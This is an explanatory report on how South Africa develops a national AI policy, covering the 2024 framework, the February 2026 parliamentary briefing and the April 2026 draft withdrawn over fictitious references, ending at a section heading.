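# South Africa's plan to finalise a national AI policy

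## How South Africa turns a policy proposal into rules

South Africa has no national policy on artificial intelligence (AI), though its government has been preparing one since at least 2024. In February 2026 officials told Parliament that they would publish a draft for comment and finalise the policy between April 2026 and March 2027. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT) published the draft on 10 April. Sixteen days later its minister, Solly Malatsi, announced the draft's withdrawal because the reference list contained "various fictitious sources" (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). DCDT now expects to bring a redraft to Cabinet by March 2027 and to invite public comment only after that (van Rooyen, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, 2026).

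### Policy, Act and regulation

In South Africa, a government policy is a statement of intent. The Presidency's *National Policy Development Framework 2020* (2020) describes it as policy makers' response to a problem in society, with goals and a plan for reaching them. Cabinet approved the framework on 2 December 2020 to give departments a common procedure. Until then, each department had worked to its own standards, and the Presidency had found officials confusing policies, strategies, frameworks and laws. People outside government confuse them too. Acts Online's *Draft National Policy on Artificial Intelligence Progresses to Economic Cluster* (2026) placed the AI draft in a "legislative development process" and advised businesses on what to do before the policy was "enacted", although policies, unlike laws, are not enacted.

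Parliament makes laws by passing Acts. An Act begins as a Bill and takes effect once the President has signed it and announced a starting date. A regulation is a set of more detailed rules that a minister makes under an Act. Its authority comes entirely from that Act, so a court can strike it down if the minister exceeds the powers the Act grants. A policy does not have the force of law, even if it is a white paper, which sets out the government's final and most complete position on a subject.

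Even a finished AI policy would not itself bind companies. If it called for advertisers to label AI-generated pictures, an advertiser who ignored it would break no law unless an existing statute already covered the case. Labelling would become a legal duty only if Parliament wrote it into an Act, or if a minister put it into regulations under an existing Act that gave the minister power over advertising.

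The policy still matters because officials use a policy to decide which laws to draft, which department does what and where the money goes. The Presidency also wants departments to have a policy document in place before they draft a Bill. The same guide acknowledges that departments have often skipped that stage, and says this has led to weak Bills that invite legal challenges. Cabinet approved the guide, but it cannot stop Parliament from legislating. In November 2026, with no sign of an AI policy, MPs were already considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026).

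Section 85(2)(b) of the Constitution gives the President and the other members of Cabinet the power to develop and implement national policy. Malatsi cited that clause, and no Act of Parliament, as his authority for publishing the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026). The deadlines therefore look like political commitments that ministers can move, rather than legal duties that a court could enforce.

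### The route to Cabinet, and back to Cabinet

A policy starts in a department, where officials diagnose a problem, compare ways of dealing with it, consult the people affected and write a draft. The Presidency's guide says the department should set the direction and experts should make sure that the data and advice are sound. It advises against doing all the work in-house or handing it all to consultants or academics. DCDT wrote in the April 2026 draft that it had followed this guide, in a process it called "phased, consultative, and evidence-based".

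The proposal next goes through the Socio-Economic Impact Assessment System (SEIAS), which Cabinet approved in 2015. SEIAS replaced a form of regulatory assessment that focused on costs and benefits to business and that departments hardly used during a two-year pilot. The Presidency's *Socio-Economic Impact Assessment System (SEIAS) Application Manual* (2020) divides the work into two reports. The department compares its options in an initial report of 15 to 20 pages, then examines its chosen option in a final report of 20 to 30 pages. The final report covers who would benefit, who would bear the costs, the risks, how the proposal fits national priorities and how officials will monitor the results. Policy and Research Services, a unit in the Presidency, circulates each report to experts in government and either returns it for revision or signs it off, normally within 7 to 14 days (30 for a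 complex proposal).

The "SEIAS certificate" is a series of forms that the unit issues at different stages. A cluster form lets the department take its proposal to other departments and is valid for two months. A preliminary form lets it ask Cabinet for permission to publish the draft and is valid for six months. After public comment, the department must update its assessment and obtain a final form before it asks Cabinet to adopt the policy. The Presidency's template for the final report, *Socio-Economic Impact Assessment System (SEIAS) Revised (2020)* (2020), gives six months for sign-off forms in general, which does not quite match the manual. DCDT had its clearance by 24 February 2026, so any six-month form from that round had lapsed by late August, and the redraft needs new ones.

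The Socio-Economic Impact Assessment System (SEIAS) is used to assess a proposal's consequences. Under its manual, departments should support their analysis with evidence, but neither of the manual's two lists of what a report must contain includes a check that the cited works exist.

Once the department has a cluster form, it seeks agreement from the rest of the government. Every department has a director-general, its most senior civil servant, and the directors-general meet in clusters arranged by subject. Their agreement matters because an AI policy gives work to departments that did not write it. The law firm Baker McKenzie reported that DCDT had the agreement of all the directors-general's clusters by the February briefing, and read this as a sign of broad support across departments. That seems a fair reading of their support for the policy's direction, but their agreement is little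 evidence of how closely anyone had read the text.

After officials have considered a proposal, it goes to a cluster of ministers, whose job is to settle disputes between departments before it reaches the full Cabinet. When the Presidency wrote its guide, there were five ministerial clusters, each matched to a Cabinet committee. The AI draft went to the economic cluster. According to Musgrave (2026), in *South Africa's draft AI policy headed to cabinet*, it still had to go to that cluster's ministers and then to a Cabinet committee before publication.

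The full Cabinet, which the President chairs and only ministers attend as of right, considers a policy twice. The first time, it decides only whether to release the draft for public comment. Cabinet gave the AI draft that approval on 25 March 2026, in a meeting that it combined with a special sitting on 1 April. The government keeps the text private until Cabinet gives this approval, and *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that DCDT will also withhold the redraft until Cabinet approves it for comment.

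The government publishes draft policies in the Government Gazette, the state's official journal. The Gazette also carries new laws and regulations, but the drafts in it have no legal effect. Malatsi's notice of 10 April, number 3880 in Gazette 54477, ran to 86 pages with the draft attached and invited written comments for sixty days. At this stage the department must also put its preliminary SEIAS report on its website, so that commenters can see what the government thinks its proposal will cost. Withdrawing a draft also requires a notice in the Gazette. Malatsi announced the withdrawal in April, but the notice that made it official, quoted in ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026), is dated 12 June.

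When the comment period closes, officials collate the submissions and revise the text. The Presidency expects them to tell contributors how their comments were handled and why any were rejected. The revised policy then goes through a final SEIAS and returns to the clusters and then to Cabinet. It becomes government policy only when Cabinet approves it this second time. The April 2026 draft never got that far, but it had passed every stage before publication without any of the bodies involved discovering its invented references. The news outlet News24 found them.

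The Presidency's standard allows three to five months for diagnosing the problem, one to two for designing the policy and three for getting it through the clusters and Cabinet, or seven to ten months in all. The guide gives a total of 12 to 21 months, but the rows of its table come near that figure only with the time for planning the implementation, monitoring and evaluation included. No row sets aside time for public comment. By this standard, the redraft, which DCDT began in May 2026 and plans to bring to Cabinet by March 2027, is slow but not abnormal, though it repeats work the department had already done once.

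Law-making starts roughly where this route ends. The Presidency's chart for a Bill runs to step 20, and includes a new pair of SEIAS reports, two rounds of public comment, certification by the state's legal advisers, scrutiny by a committee of MPs, votes in both houses of Parliament and the President's signature. Regulations need only six steps and no vote in Parliament. The minister publishes a draft, takes comments, has the state law advisers certify the result and then approves it. The shortest way from an AI policy to a binding AI rule is therefore a regulation under an existing Act, such as the Protection of Personal Information Act of 2013 (POPIA), the country's data protection law. However, the minister can go only as far as that Act allows.

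### The financial year

South African officials date their plans by the government's financial year, so "2026/27" means 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2027. When officials promised in February 2026 to finalise the policy in 2026/27, they gave themselves up to thirteen months.

Dating plans by financial year makes some delays easy to miss. In the April 2026 draft, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies set out a three-year plan in which "Year 1 (2025/26)" included finalising the policy, but that year had ended ten days before the draft appeared. The redraft faces a similar problem. If Cabinet approves it for comment in March 2027 and the public again gets sixty days, the comment period will close after the financial year ends, and revision and a second Cabinet approval will still have to follow. The redraft could therefore reach Cabinet on schedule and still be finalised too late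 to keep the promise made in February 2026.

### The people and the parties

DCDT drafts the policy, and Malatsi, as minister, answers for it. According to the Presidency, a minister gives political direction, argues for the department's proposals in Cabinet and accounts to Parliament. The director-general advises the minister, runs the department and carries out what the minister and Cabinet decide. In April 2026 the acting director-general was Omega Shelembe, who signed the draft's foreword. The public was to send comments to M. Mashologu, a deputy who heads the branch for the digital society and economy. Alfred Mmoto, a deputy who heads policy development and strategy, spoke to MPs about the policy in February.

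These MPs sit on the National Assembly's Portfolio Committee on Communications and Digital Technologies, which oversees the department. It is unclear whether such a committee has any say in the content of a policy. The Presidency's definitions say that Parliament debates and votes on a green paper, the discussion document that comes before a white paper. But the Presidency's flow chart for making a policy includes no parliamentary vote, and the AI draft followed the flow chart. The committee's influence on the policy therefore comes mostly from its right to ask questions. It used that right in May 2026, when it called DCDT in to explain the withdrawal, as Parliament of South Africa (2026) announced, and ITWeb reported that the answers did not satisfy it. In November officials told the committee that they had no mandate to brief it on the redraft. A Bill would give the committee more influence,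 because a portfolio committee must consider a Bill before the National Assembly votes on it.

Party politics complicates the relationship between Malatsi, the minister, and the portfolio committee that questions him. Malatsi belongs to the Democratic Alliance (DA), while the committee's chair, Khusela Sangoni-Diko, belongs to the African National Congress (ANC). The two parties compete in elections but govern together. The ANC had governed alone since the 1990s, but in the election of May 2024 it lost its majority, winning 159 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly. It then formed a coalition, which it calls a government of national unity, with the DA, until then the main opposition party, and several smaller parties.

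A government that published a policy with made-up sources would face hard questions in most parliaments, so that rivalry alone does not explain the committee's questions. The ANC's study group, made up of the party's MPs who work on the subject, demanded that Malatsi explain himself and identify the officials responsible. It also asked for a redraft with genuine consultation rather than calling for the policy to be abandoned. *Parly chairperson touts 'adaptive' regulatory regime* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Sangoni-Diko has since argued in a speech that good AI governance gives a country a strategic advantage and does not hold back innovation.

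The procedure does not fit a coalition government well. In the Presidency's 2020 guide, policy begins with the manifesto of "the Governing Party", but no single party has governed since 2024. The coalition also makes responsibility harder to assign. Malatsi signed the Gazette notice, but ministers are collectively responsible for Cabinet decisions, and the Cabinet that approved the April 2026 draft for publication included ministers from both parties, under an ANC president.

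## From the first proposals to the 2024 framework

The coalition inherited the AI policy from the ANC government, which set up the Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution in 2019. "Fourth Industrial Revolution" is a common label for the economic change that people expect from AI, robotics, biotechnology and other new technologies. The commission's members came from universities, business and civil society, and they advised the state on skills and research. They studied the strategies of thirteen countries, from the United States and China to Kenya and Tunisia, according to *Adopting artificial intelligence for all citizens* (Chiwewe and Marivate, 2025). They recommended that the state build its own capacity to research and use AI, and warned that South Africa had too few AI professionals and needed heavy investment in data centres and broadband.

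The commission reported in 2020. Mzekandaba (2026), in *Timeline for SA's national AI policy revealed*, reports that Mlindi Mashologu of DCDT told MPs that officials had started on an AI framework in the background that same year. Little of this work was visible from outside. Mawson (2026), in *SA's AI policy moves to comment phase*, dates the policy only from April 2024, when DCDT published a first discussion document.

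In 2021, South Africa led the development of *Artificial Intelligence for Africa*, a blueprint to help African states write AI policies and strategies. Mashologu described this as work for the African Union. Chiwewe and Marivate say it was done within Smart Africa, an alliance of African states, with support from Germany's development agency, while South Africa held the African Union's presidency. South Africa published its own draft policy five years later.

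The government also opened the Artificial Intelligence Institute of South Africa in 2022, with hubs at four universities in Tshwane, Johannesburg, the Free State and the Western Cape. These appear to be the hubs listed in the April 2026 draft: the University of Johannesburg, Tshwane University of Technology, Central University of Technology and, for military work, Stellenbosch. The institute seems not to have been securely established or funded. Three years after the institute opened, the policy in preparation still called for "formally establishing and funding an AI Institute", according to Daily Maverick's *SA’s draft AI policy drives ubuntu into the algorithm* (2025).

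Other government bodies besides DCDT were also working on AI policy. The science department's ten-year plan called for an AI strategy and an ethics framework, and the National Advisory Council on Innovation had begun a project, led by the state's main research council, to recommend a national strategy. DCDT's 2024 framework does not mention that project, so it is unclear whether either effort influenced the other.

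### The 2024 framework

Some readers of the April 2024 discussion document found it full of errors and unfinished thoughts, while others thought it a good first step, according to Pretorius, Ongeso and Valodia (2024), in *South Africa takes first steps to crafting AI policy*. A key criticism was that DCDT had ignored the government's own draft policy on data and cloud computing. The law firm Werksmans noted that the document proposed dates for passing particular AI regulations. The document also proposed a council of AI experts to help define the strategy, and DCDT set one up the same month, according to Engineering News' *Deadline looms for comments on framework*. It is unclear what the council contributed. The April 2026 draft's account of how DCDT wrote it mentions a working group but no expert council.

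Malatsi became minister in July 2024, and the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT) released the *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* (2024) on 14 August. The framework is about thirteen pages long, including references, and DCDT called it a first step towards a policy. It gives two main reasons for having a national policy. The policy would let each sector, such as health, education or finance, develop a strategy that suits its needs, and it would give regulators a basis for AI rules and "potentially an AI Act". The framework no longer includes dates for regulations.

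DCDT based its analysis on the "futures triangle", a method from futures studies, which it attributes to the scholar Sohail Inayatullah. The method sorts what shapes the future into three groups and then looks at how they interact:

- The *push of the present* covers pressures already at work. DCDT listed technical progress, the economy's need for growth, demand for better services and the spread of AI rules abroad.
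- The *pull of the future* covers the goals people want to reach. DCDT's were a transformed economy with less unemployment, greater social equity, sustainable development and leadership in AI within Africa.
- The *weight of the past* covers what holds change back. DCDT named unequal access to technology, inequalities rooted in the country's history, resistance to change within institutions and outdated laws.

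DCDT then considered these in pairs. Push and pull both favour adopting AI, so DCDT concluded that momentum for a policy was strong, but that the government would have to balance quick adoption against long-term social goals. Push and weight conflict because companies and officials under pressure to adopt AI may leave behind people who lack internet access, so DCDT proposed investing in digital infrastructure. Pull and weight also conflict because old inequalities stand in the way of a fairer society. To address this, DCDT proposed investing in education and infrastructure and reforming the rules.

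The triangle is a reasonable way to organise a discussion, and the law firm Michalsons credited the framework with covering problems that many "first-world" AI policies do not, such as historical inequality and a shortage of resources. But the method doesn't rank the goals or estimate what any of them would cost, and the four pushes contain no numbers, although DCDT called them "quantitative factors". The framework then turns to its pillars, or areas for action, without explaining how they follow from the triangle.

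There are twelve pillars, although the contents page lists only nine.

| Pillar | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Talent development | AI in curricula from basic education upwards; specialised training; partnerships with industry |
| Digital infrastructure | Supercomputers; mobile and fibre networks |
| Research, development and innovation | Research centres; funding and incentives for research and start-ups |
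| Public sector implementation | AI in administration; guidelines for its use in government |
| Ethical AI guidelines | Guidelines for responsible practice, in line with human rights |
| Privacy and data protection | Stronger data protection law; common standards for handling data |
| Safety and security | Cybersecurity protocols; ways to identify and reduce risks |
| Transparency and explainability | Systems with understandable outputs; public awareness campaigns |
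| Fairness and mitigating bias | Methods to find and reduce bias; training data that represent the whole population |
| Human control of technology | Human oversight of critical decisions, especially with generative AI |
| Professional responsibility | A code of conduct and ethics training for AI professionals |
| Cultural and human values | AI that promotes well-being, equality and sustainability; broad participation in policy making |

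Few people would object to anything on this list, partly because it leaves the difficult decisions for later. The framework compares AI to electricity and the internet but does not define it, so nobody can tell which software a future rule would cover. It refers to "regulators" without naming any, and it does not divide the work among departments. It promises investment but does not say how much or where the money would come from.

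The framework recommends that people should oversee "critical" AI decisions and that AI systems should produce outputs people can understand. If a bank's AI system turned down a loan application, however, the framework does not specify whether that decision would be critical, which authority would check the bank, or what the applicant could do about the refusal.

Timcke, Schroeder and Haller (2024), of the Cape Town think tank Research ICT Africa, made the fullest published criticism along these lines in *Scaffolding for the South Africa National AI Policy Framework*. They praised the framework's emphasis on evidence but argued that its failure to assign responsibilities made it a poor guide for later work, and that strained budgets added to the uncertainty. They also objected to particular pillars. DCDT wanted wider internet coverage, but Research ICT Africa's surveys had found that many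 people could not afford to use the internet where it was available. DCDT also wanted AI in the curriculum, but did not distinguish between teaching pupils about AI and using AI to teach them. It proposed training specialists but had no plan to keep them in the country.

DCDT could fairly reply that this was only a first step. That is a good reason to leave budgets for later, since they depend on what the government decides to do, but a weaker reason to put off the question of regulators, because people commenting on a proposed rule need some idea of who would enforce it. Timcke and colleagues thought it was "not too early" to start comparing possible arrangements.

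### What DCDT learned from other countries

Before releasing the framework, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT) compared the strategies of the Netherlands, Chile, Thailand, Norway and Rwanda, and looked at the EU's AI Act, which imposes stricter duties on riskier uses of AI. A summary of *South Africa's Journey Toward A National AI Policy* (2026), a presentation by DCDT officials, dates this benchmarking to July 2024. That was only weeks before the release, so the benchmarking may have served more to check a largely written text than to shape it.

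None of the five countries was among the thirteen that the presidential commission had studied. Smaller economies may well be better models for South Africa than the United States or China, but DCDT did not give that as its reason, and the framework mentions neither the five countries nor any lesson from them. One lesson emerged in February 2026, when, according to TechCentral, Alfred Mmoto of DCDT told MPs that after the exercise the department agreed that EU regulations were "concerning". He was answering a point about over-regulation and innovation, and he described South Africa's approach as "middle of the road". TechCentral did not specify which EU rules worried the department.

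### The thirty-two submissions

In August 2024, according to Werksmans, DCDT asked the public to email comments to two officials by the end of September. It republished the framework on 25 October with a new deadline of 29 November, which is why some sources, including the OECD's *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* (2026), date the framework to October.

DCDT received 32 submissions, according to the explanatory note to the April 2026 draft. The note does not list the contributors or describe what they asked for or what DCDT changed as a result. One contributor, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published a summary of its comments. Mozilla supported the focus on ethics and privacy but wanted a firm commitment to open-source AI, clear means of enforcement and a link to existing data policies. It also asked for support for local AI infrastructure, to reduce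 dependence on global companies, and for attention to AI's environmental impact and the treatment of workers. It complained that DCDT had not made the framework readily accessible to the public.

Some of Mozilla's requests are similar to proposals in the April 2026 draft, which proposed a body to monitor compliance and fair wages for South Africans doing AI work for foreign companies. Others may have asked for the same things, so the similarity does not show that Mozilla's comments influenced the draft.

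Thirty-two submissions is a small number for a policy meant to affect every sector. Mzekandaba (2025) reported in *Malatsi vows to finalise SA's AI policy* that another DCDT proposal drew more than 19,000 in 2025. That proposal concerned whether foreign companies such as the satellite internet provider Starlink could obtain telecoms licences without selling a share of their local business to historically disadvantaged South Africans. The question was concrete and politically charged, whereas the framework gave people little to oppose. Poor publicity may also have kept the number down, if Mozilla was right about access.

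### Nineteen months to Cabinet

Nineteen months passed between the framework's release in August 2024 and Cabinet's approval of a draft in March 2026. The two comment periods took up the first three and a half months. South Africa showed little public sign of progress for most of 2025, even though it was promoting AI governance internationally as president of the G20, a group of large economies. In late September Malatsi launched a G20 task force on AI in Cape Town.

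At about the same time, DCDT's AI policy lead, Dumisani Sondlo, gave the first clear outline of the policy at a government technology conference. By 1 October, Daily Maverick reported, the policy had completed the "cluster approval process" and was waiting for Cabinet. On 24 October, Malatsi told ITWeb that officials had finished reviewing the comments and that the policy would go to one of the next Cabinet meetings.

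It took another five months. When officials briefed MPs in February 2026, the draft still had to go to the ministers' committees, so the approval reported in October probably came from the directors-general.

DCDT spent about ten months, from December 2024 to September 2025, reviewing 32 submissions, writing the draft and getting other departments to agree. The draft then waited almost six months for ministers. DCDT took well over twice as long as the Presidency's standard allows for these stages, although it already had a framework to build on and reused the futures triangle almost word for word.

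Malatsi denied that anyone had held the policy up on purpose, and none of the critics below accused anyone of blocking the draft. He said that consultation has many layers, from public comment to the clusters and Cabinet, and conceded that these steps often delay policies "unnecessarily". They plausibly account for some of the delay, but every department has to follow them, so they do not explain why this policy took so much longer than the standard. Workload may have played a part, though Malatsi did not offer it as a reason. DCDT was also working through the 19,000 submissions on telecoms licences and overseeing eleven state-owned entities, including an insolvent post office.

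Critics were more concerned with the consequences of the delay than with its cause. The Institute for Security Studies' *South Africa's AI dilemma* noted that Rwanda, Senegal and Kenya had already developed clear AI strategies. In December 2025, ITWeb's *What the National AI Policy will mean for business* described little progress since the framework, and in February 2026 the firm Ellipsis, which Mawson quotes, reported "concern about how long this process is taking". Daily Maverick suspected that the government's institutions were a bigger obstacle than the policy's design. It also warned that the policy did not explicitly address AI agents, which can act on their own and were by then a fast-growing part of the industry.

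After the long wait, it was still unclear whether the policy would lead to legislation. The framework had raised the possibility of an AI Act, but Sondlo now said, "We are not going to go for legislation at all with this policy." Each sector would instead choose from a menu of options. Three weeks later, Malatsi said that after Cabinet, the policy could go to Parliament "as a Bill". He may only have been describing how policies can lead to laws, but businesses trying to prepare had received two different answers from the same department.

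When ITWeb asked whether a text begun in 2024 could still fit the technology, Malatsi said the department could start "engaging with the experts in the field about fine-tuning the policy" once Cabinet had approved the text.

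## What officials told Parliament in February 2026

Four months after Malatsi said the AI policy would go to one of the next Cabinet meetings, Cabinet still had not seen it. On 24 February 2026, DCDT officials briefed the portfolio committee, with Shaik Imraan Subrathie as acting chair, on how they were writing the policy, how they planned to carry it out and when they would finish. Mlindi Mashologu, who led the work on the policy, and his fellow deputy Alfred Mmoto did most of the talking. Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, the director-general at the time, also answered questions.

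Press accounts differ on which of the two deputies said what. Mzekandaba, writing for ITWeb, attributed the presentation on AI to Mashologu, while TechCentral attributed nearly everything about AI to Mmoto and did not mention Mashologu. Five months earlier, Mashologu (2025) had made several of the same points in *Artificial Intelligence Fertilizing the Agricultural Sector*, a set of slides for a farming audience, including the use of AI to digitise indigenous music and art. Some remarks TechCentral attributed to Mmoto may therefore be Mashologu's.

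### The promised dates

Mashologu described the remaining steps to MPs. The table combines his dates with those TechCentral and Baker McKenzie reported from the same meeting.

| Step | Promised date |
|---|---|
| Committees of ministers consider the draft | Early March 2026 |
| Cabinet decides whether to release it for comment | Later in March 2026 |
| DCDT publishes it in the Government Gazette | Later in March 2026 |
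| The public comments | 60 days from publication |
| DCDT revises the policy and the government adopts it | Financial year 2026/27, ending 31 March 2027 |
| Sector strategies, regulations and guidelines follow | Financial year 2027/28, ending 31 March 2028 |

The last two rows show why some reports gave 2026/27 as the end date and others 2027/28. DCDT expected to finish the policy document in 2026/27, and TechCentral opened its report with that date. Mzekandaba opened with 2027/28, when DCDT expected to complete the whole process, including the regulations and guidelines based on the policy. The later date also appeared in TechCabal's *South Africa chose flexibility over control in its new AI policy* (2026), as the year the government expected to implement the policy fully. These reports are compatible, but someone who read only one of them could be wrong by a year about when the policy itself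 was due.

The sources also differ, to a lesser extent, on the timing of the regulations. Mzekandaba reported that DCDT would develop them *by* 2027/28, while Baker McKenzie expected them to follow *from* 2027/28. On Baker McKenzie's account, the plan had a start date for the regulations but no completion date.

The regulations matter more to most people than the policy, because a policy does not bind companies. A hospital using AI to read X-rays would have learned the government's intentions about required checks in 2026/27. Any new legal duties would have come a year later at the earliest, unless a regulator acted sooner under its existing powers.

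The dates given in February were later than those planned earlier. Mashologu's slides of September 2025 had put the sector strategies, the regulations and guidelines, and the implementation of the policy all in 2026/27. Before that, ITWeb (2025) had reported that the policy framework would go out for official evaluation in April 2025, as part of a gazetted process. Neither ITWeb nor TechCentral mentioned these earlier dates when reporting on the briefing, so it is unclear whether MPs knew how far the timetable had slipped.

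### What the officials said about the policy

Mashologu's main argument for a policy was that AI is "distributed unevenly" and that the government needed to correct this. He called the principle behind this intergenerational equity, which in his slides means sharing the benefits and harms of AI fairly between present and future generations. He also wanted AI to support growth and the state to become better at regulating and using it. Each sector would use the policy to write its own strategy, rather than follow one detailed set of rules for everyone, and several existing regulators would share the oversight.

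According to TechCentral, Mmoto said that South Africa needed "guardrails" against deepfakes and disinformation. He warned that AI systems trained without local data would probably be biased, and said developers should use data covering all of the country's population groups. He said the state should be able to take developers "to task" if their systems harmed society. He also wanted language models for languages with few speakers. Baker McKenzie named two of these languages as "Koi and Satsang", probably a mishearing of Khoi and San.

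Mmoto illustrated human oversight with the example of someone applying for a government service. He said the state could not use AI as "just a black box" in such a case and that a person would have to be involved in the decision. It is unclear from the reports whether an official would have to review every application or only those the system rejected.

The reports also differ on the number of pillars in the policy. TechCentral counted fourteen and Baker McKenzie five, while the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies presented six at a conference the following day. Mashologu's slides show six pillars divided into fourteen "building blocks", so TechCentral seems to have counted the blocks. Baker McKenzie left out the pillar on economic growth and put some of its contents under skills.

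The fourteen blocks closely match the twelve pillars of the 2024 framework. DCDT grouped the subjects under new headings and added two blocks, one on start-ups and small businesses and one on international collaboration and competitiveness.

### Steps that belonged to a wider plan

TechCentral also listed practical steps that Mmoto had announced. By June, DCDT would set up a quarterly digital economy forum with five workstreams. It would form a working group with the department for cooperative governance and the association that represents municipalities, to improve how by-laws are carried out. It would also publish a concept document for a "national evidence hub".

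A second group of steps would follow from July to December. DCDT would get a regulators' forum running, review the national digital skills framework, open desks for investors and start-ups, and draw up a road map for coordinating legislation. It would also launch regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test new products under a regulator's supervision. TechCentral dated these steps to "next year", which probably means the second half of 2026, since the first group ran until June.

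TechCentral presented all this as following from a recent colloquium on the AI policy framework, but most of it appears to belong to a broader reform of telecoms and digital policy. DCDT held a colloquium on 17 October 2025. Ndlovu (2025), in *Legislative overhaul on the cards for South Africa's ICT sector*, reported beforehand that it was meant to gather ideas for rewriting the laws on information and communications technology. ISPA (2025), which represents internet providers, also welcomed it as a colloquium on "ICT policy reform". TechCentral reported that working groups there discussed investment, market structure, regulation, infrastructure, inclusion, innovation and skills.

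Mmoto's list fits those subjects much better than it fits AI. By-laws affect companies that lay cables or put up masts, and another item, defining "meaningful access", concerns internet connections. In *Communications and Digital Technologies Dept Budget Vote 2026/27*, Malatsi said the colloquium had produced a report that still informed the department's decisions. He discussed the AI policy later in the speech and did not connect it to the colloquium.

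Both plans include sandboxes. Mmoto's list included sandboxes for regulators of the communications sector, but TechCentral separately reported that the AI policy would provide controlled environments for testing AI systems and studying their risks. Mashologu's slides had also proposed sandboxes for AI start-ups. The regulators' forum and the investment desk have no such link to the AI policy, so their progress is little evidence of whether DCDT was keeping to its AI timetable.

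### The MPs' questions

MPs thought the timetable was too slow, and some asked whether DCDT could finish before 2027/28. Mashologu replied that officials would try to bring the policy forward. He said that if DCDT could publish the draft in March, it should be finalising the policy "by mid of the next financial year" (around the end of September 2026). Jordan-Dyani agreed that the department needed to review its time frames, and said it had already done much of the work.

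The MPs had asked about 2027/28, the date for the whole process. Mashologu replied with a hope for the policy document, which was already due in 2026/27, so he conceded less than he may have seemed to. In the press accounts, neither official offered an earlier date for the regulations.

Officials replied most fully on jobs and skills. MPs were worried about a lack of skills and AI's effect on employment, and wanted a comprehensive assessment of its impact on jobs. Jordan-Dyani said she saw more benefits than risks in adopting AI, and that job losses were the most inherent risk. DCDT was trying to reduce that risk through digital training. It was working with the country's public technical and vocational colleges, and had held a workshop with them the day before on expanding the training faster. DCDT would make sure the training covered the skills employers had identified.

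Training is a sensible response to job losses, but it does not replace the assessment MPs wanted. Without an estimate of which jobs are at risk, the department cannot know how many people to train or for what. A call-centre worker in Durban and a bookkeeper in Polokwane may both need new skills, but probably different ones and at different times. Asking employers which skills they need helps by showing where there are vacancies, but it does not identify which workers are likely to lose their jobs.

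The officials said that existing regulators would divide the work of oversight. Mashologu said that one of them would be the Independent Communications Authority of South Africa (ICASA), which regulates telecoms and broadcasting. DCDT had also spoken to the Information Regulator, which enforces the data protection law, and to others about which areas each would cover. These talks were evidently unfinished, so MPs who wanted clear lines of accountability did not get them. The department's conference presentation the next day also included an independent ethics board and an AI ombudsperson. Press reports of the briefing mention neither, although both were directly relevant to the MPs' question.

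MPs also asked about discrimination and digital inclusion. The officials' remarks about local data partly addressed that concern. A face-recognition system trained on too few dark-skinned faces will make more mistakes with them, and more representative data can reduce the problem. But representative data can also reproduce discrimination. If banks lent less to people in townships in the past, a system trained on complete and accurate records of their decisions may learn to do the same.

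MPs also asked about data residency (whether data about South Africans should stay on computers inside the country), the ethics of using AI to detect crime, and whether DCDT would do enough to make the public aware of the consultation. The published accounts include no answers to these questions, but officials may have answered them at the meeting, since ITWeb and TechCentral each reported only part of the discussion.

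The question about public awareness was a good one because so few people had commented on the 2024 framework. A 60-day consultation gives a company with lawyers reasonable time to respond to a long policy, but it does little for affected people who never hear that it is open.

### "The middle of the road"

Subrathie raised the opposite worry, that South Africa might regulate too much. He said people in India believed over-regulation stifled innovation, while the European Union (EU) disagreed. TechCentral added that the Free Market Foundation, a South African think tank, had warned the country in 2025 against blindly following EU rules on technology.

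Mmoto shared the concern about EU rules. "Ours is the middle of the road in South Africa," he said. He said the country needed a policy as a "lever" to stimulate growth, protect social well-being and become a leader in innovation.

This placed South Africa between two opposing approaches without specifying where. Mmoto's reasons support having some kind of policy, but the Indian and European governments could give the same reasons for theirs. Going by the press reports, the officials did not tell MPs which uses of AI the state would restrict or what a company would have to do before using a risky system, and MPs would have needed those details to work out where the policy fell.

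The structure DCDT described relies on existing regulators and sector strategies. Baker McKenzie compared this to the approach in Britain and India, and contrasted it with the EU's AI Act, a single law that covers many sectors. In structure, South Africa was therefore close to the Indian end of Subrathie's comparison. The content of its rules could still end up closer to the EU's if regulators wrote strict ones for banks, hospitals and employers.

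SAPeople's *South Africa AI Regulation* (2026), an opinion article published four days after the briefing, harshly criticised the middle position. It argued that South Africa had neither India's statement of principles nor Europe's binding rules, and that companies were already using automated systems to decide on loans and jobs. It predicted that the policy would arrive around early 2027 and argued that this was too late.

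The article's complaint about delay is fair and could have been stronger. The article focused on the policy's date, but any new rights depended on the regulations, which DCDT had scheduled for 2027/28. The comparison with India is less persuasive because the article itself criticises India's principles as unenforceable, so South Africa would have gained little protection by publishing a similar list sooner.

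### How much slack the timetable had

By 24 February, DCDT had cleared the SEIAS assessment and obtained the agreement of the directors-general. The draft still needed approval from the economic cluster's ministers, a Cabinet committee and the full Cabinet, all within about five weeks. The schedule was tight for a draft that had waited since October, but at this stage ministers mainly had to decide whether to release it to the public.

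The steps after publication would have been harder to complete on time. If the draft had appeared on 31 March, the comment period would have closed on 30 May. Mashologu hoped to finish by the middle of the financial year, which would have left four months for the revision and the second round of approvals. The Presidency's standard allows three months for the clusters and Cabinet alone, so officials would have had about one month for everything else.

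Finishing by September looked unrealistic, even though officials would have had the advantage of revising an existing text. The same work had taken DCDT about ten months the first time, not counting the wait for ministers, and a draft with concrete proposals was likely to attract more comments than the general framework had.

The formal promise to finish by 31 March 2027 was much safer because it left ten months after comments closed. If ministers had again taken almost six months, officials would still have had about four months to revise the text. Repeating both earlier delays would have taken sixteen months and pushed the policy to September 2027, but DCDT would have had to spend as long revising the draft as it had spent writing it.

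The first steps went nearly to plan. Cabinet completed its approval of the draft policy at the special sitting on 1 April, at most a day late, and the draft was published on 10 April, ten days late. The public had until 10 June to comment, according to SAnews, which left more than nine months of the financial year. That was enough time to handle delays in Cabinet or a large number of submissions, but the withdrawal on 26 April sent DCDT back to the drafting stage.

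## What the April 2026 draft proposed

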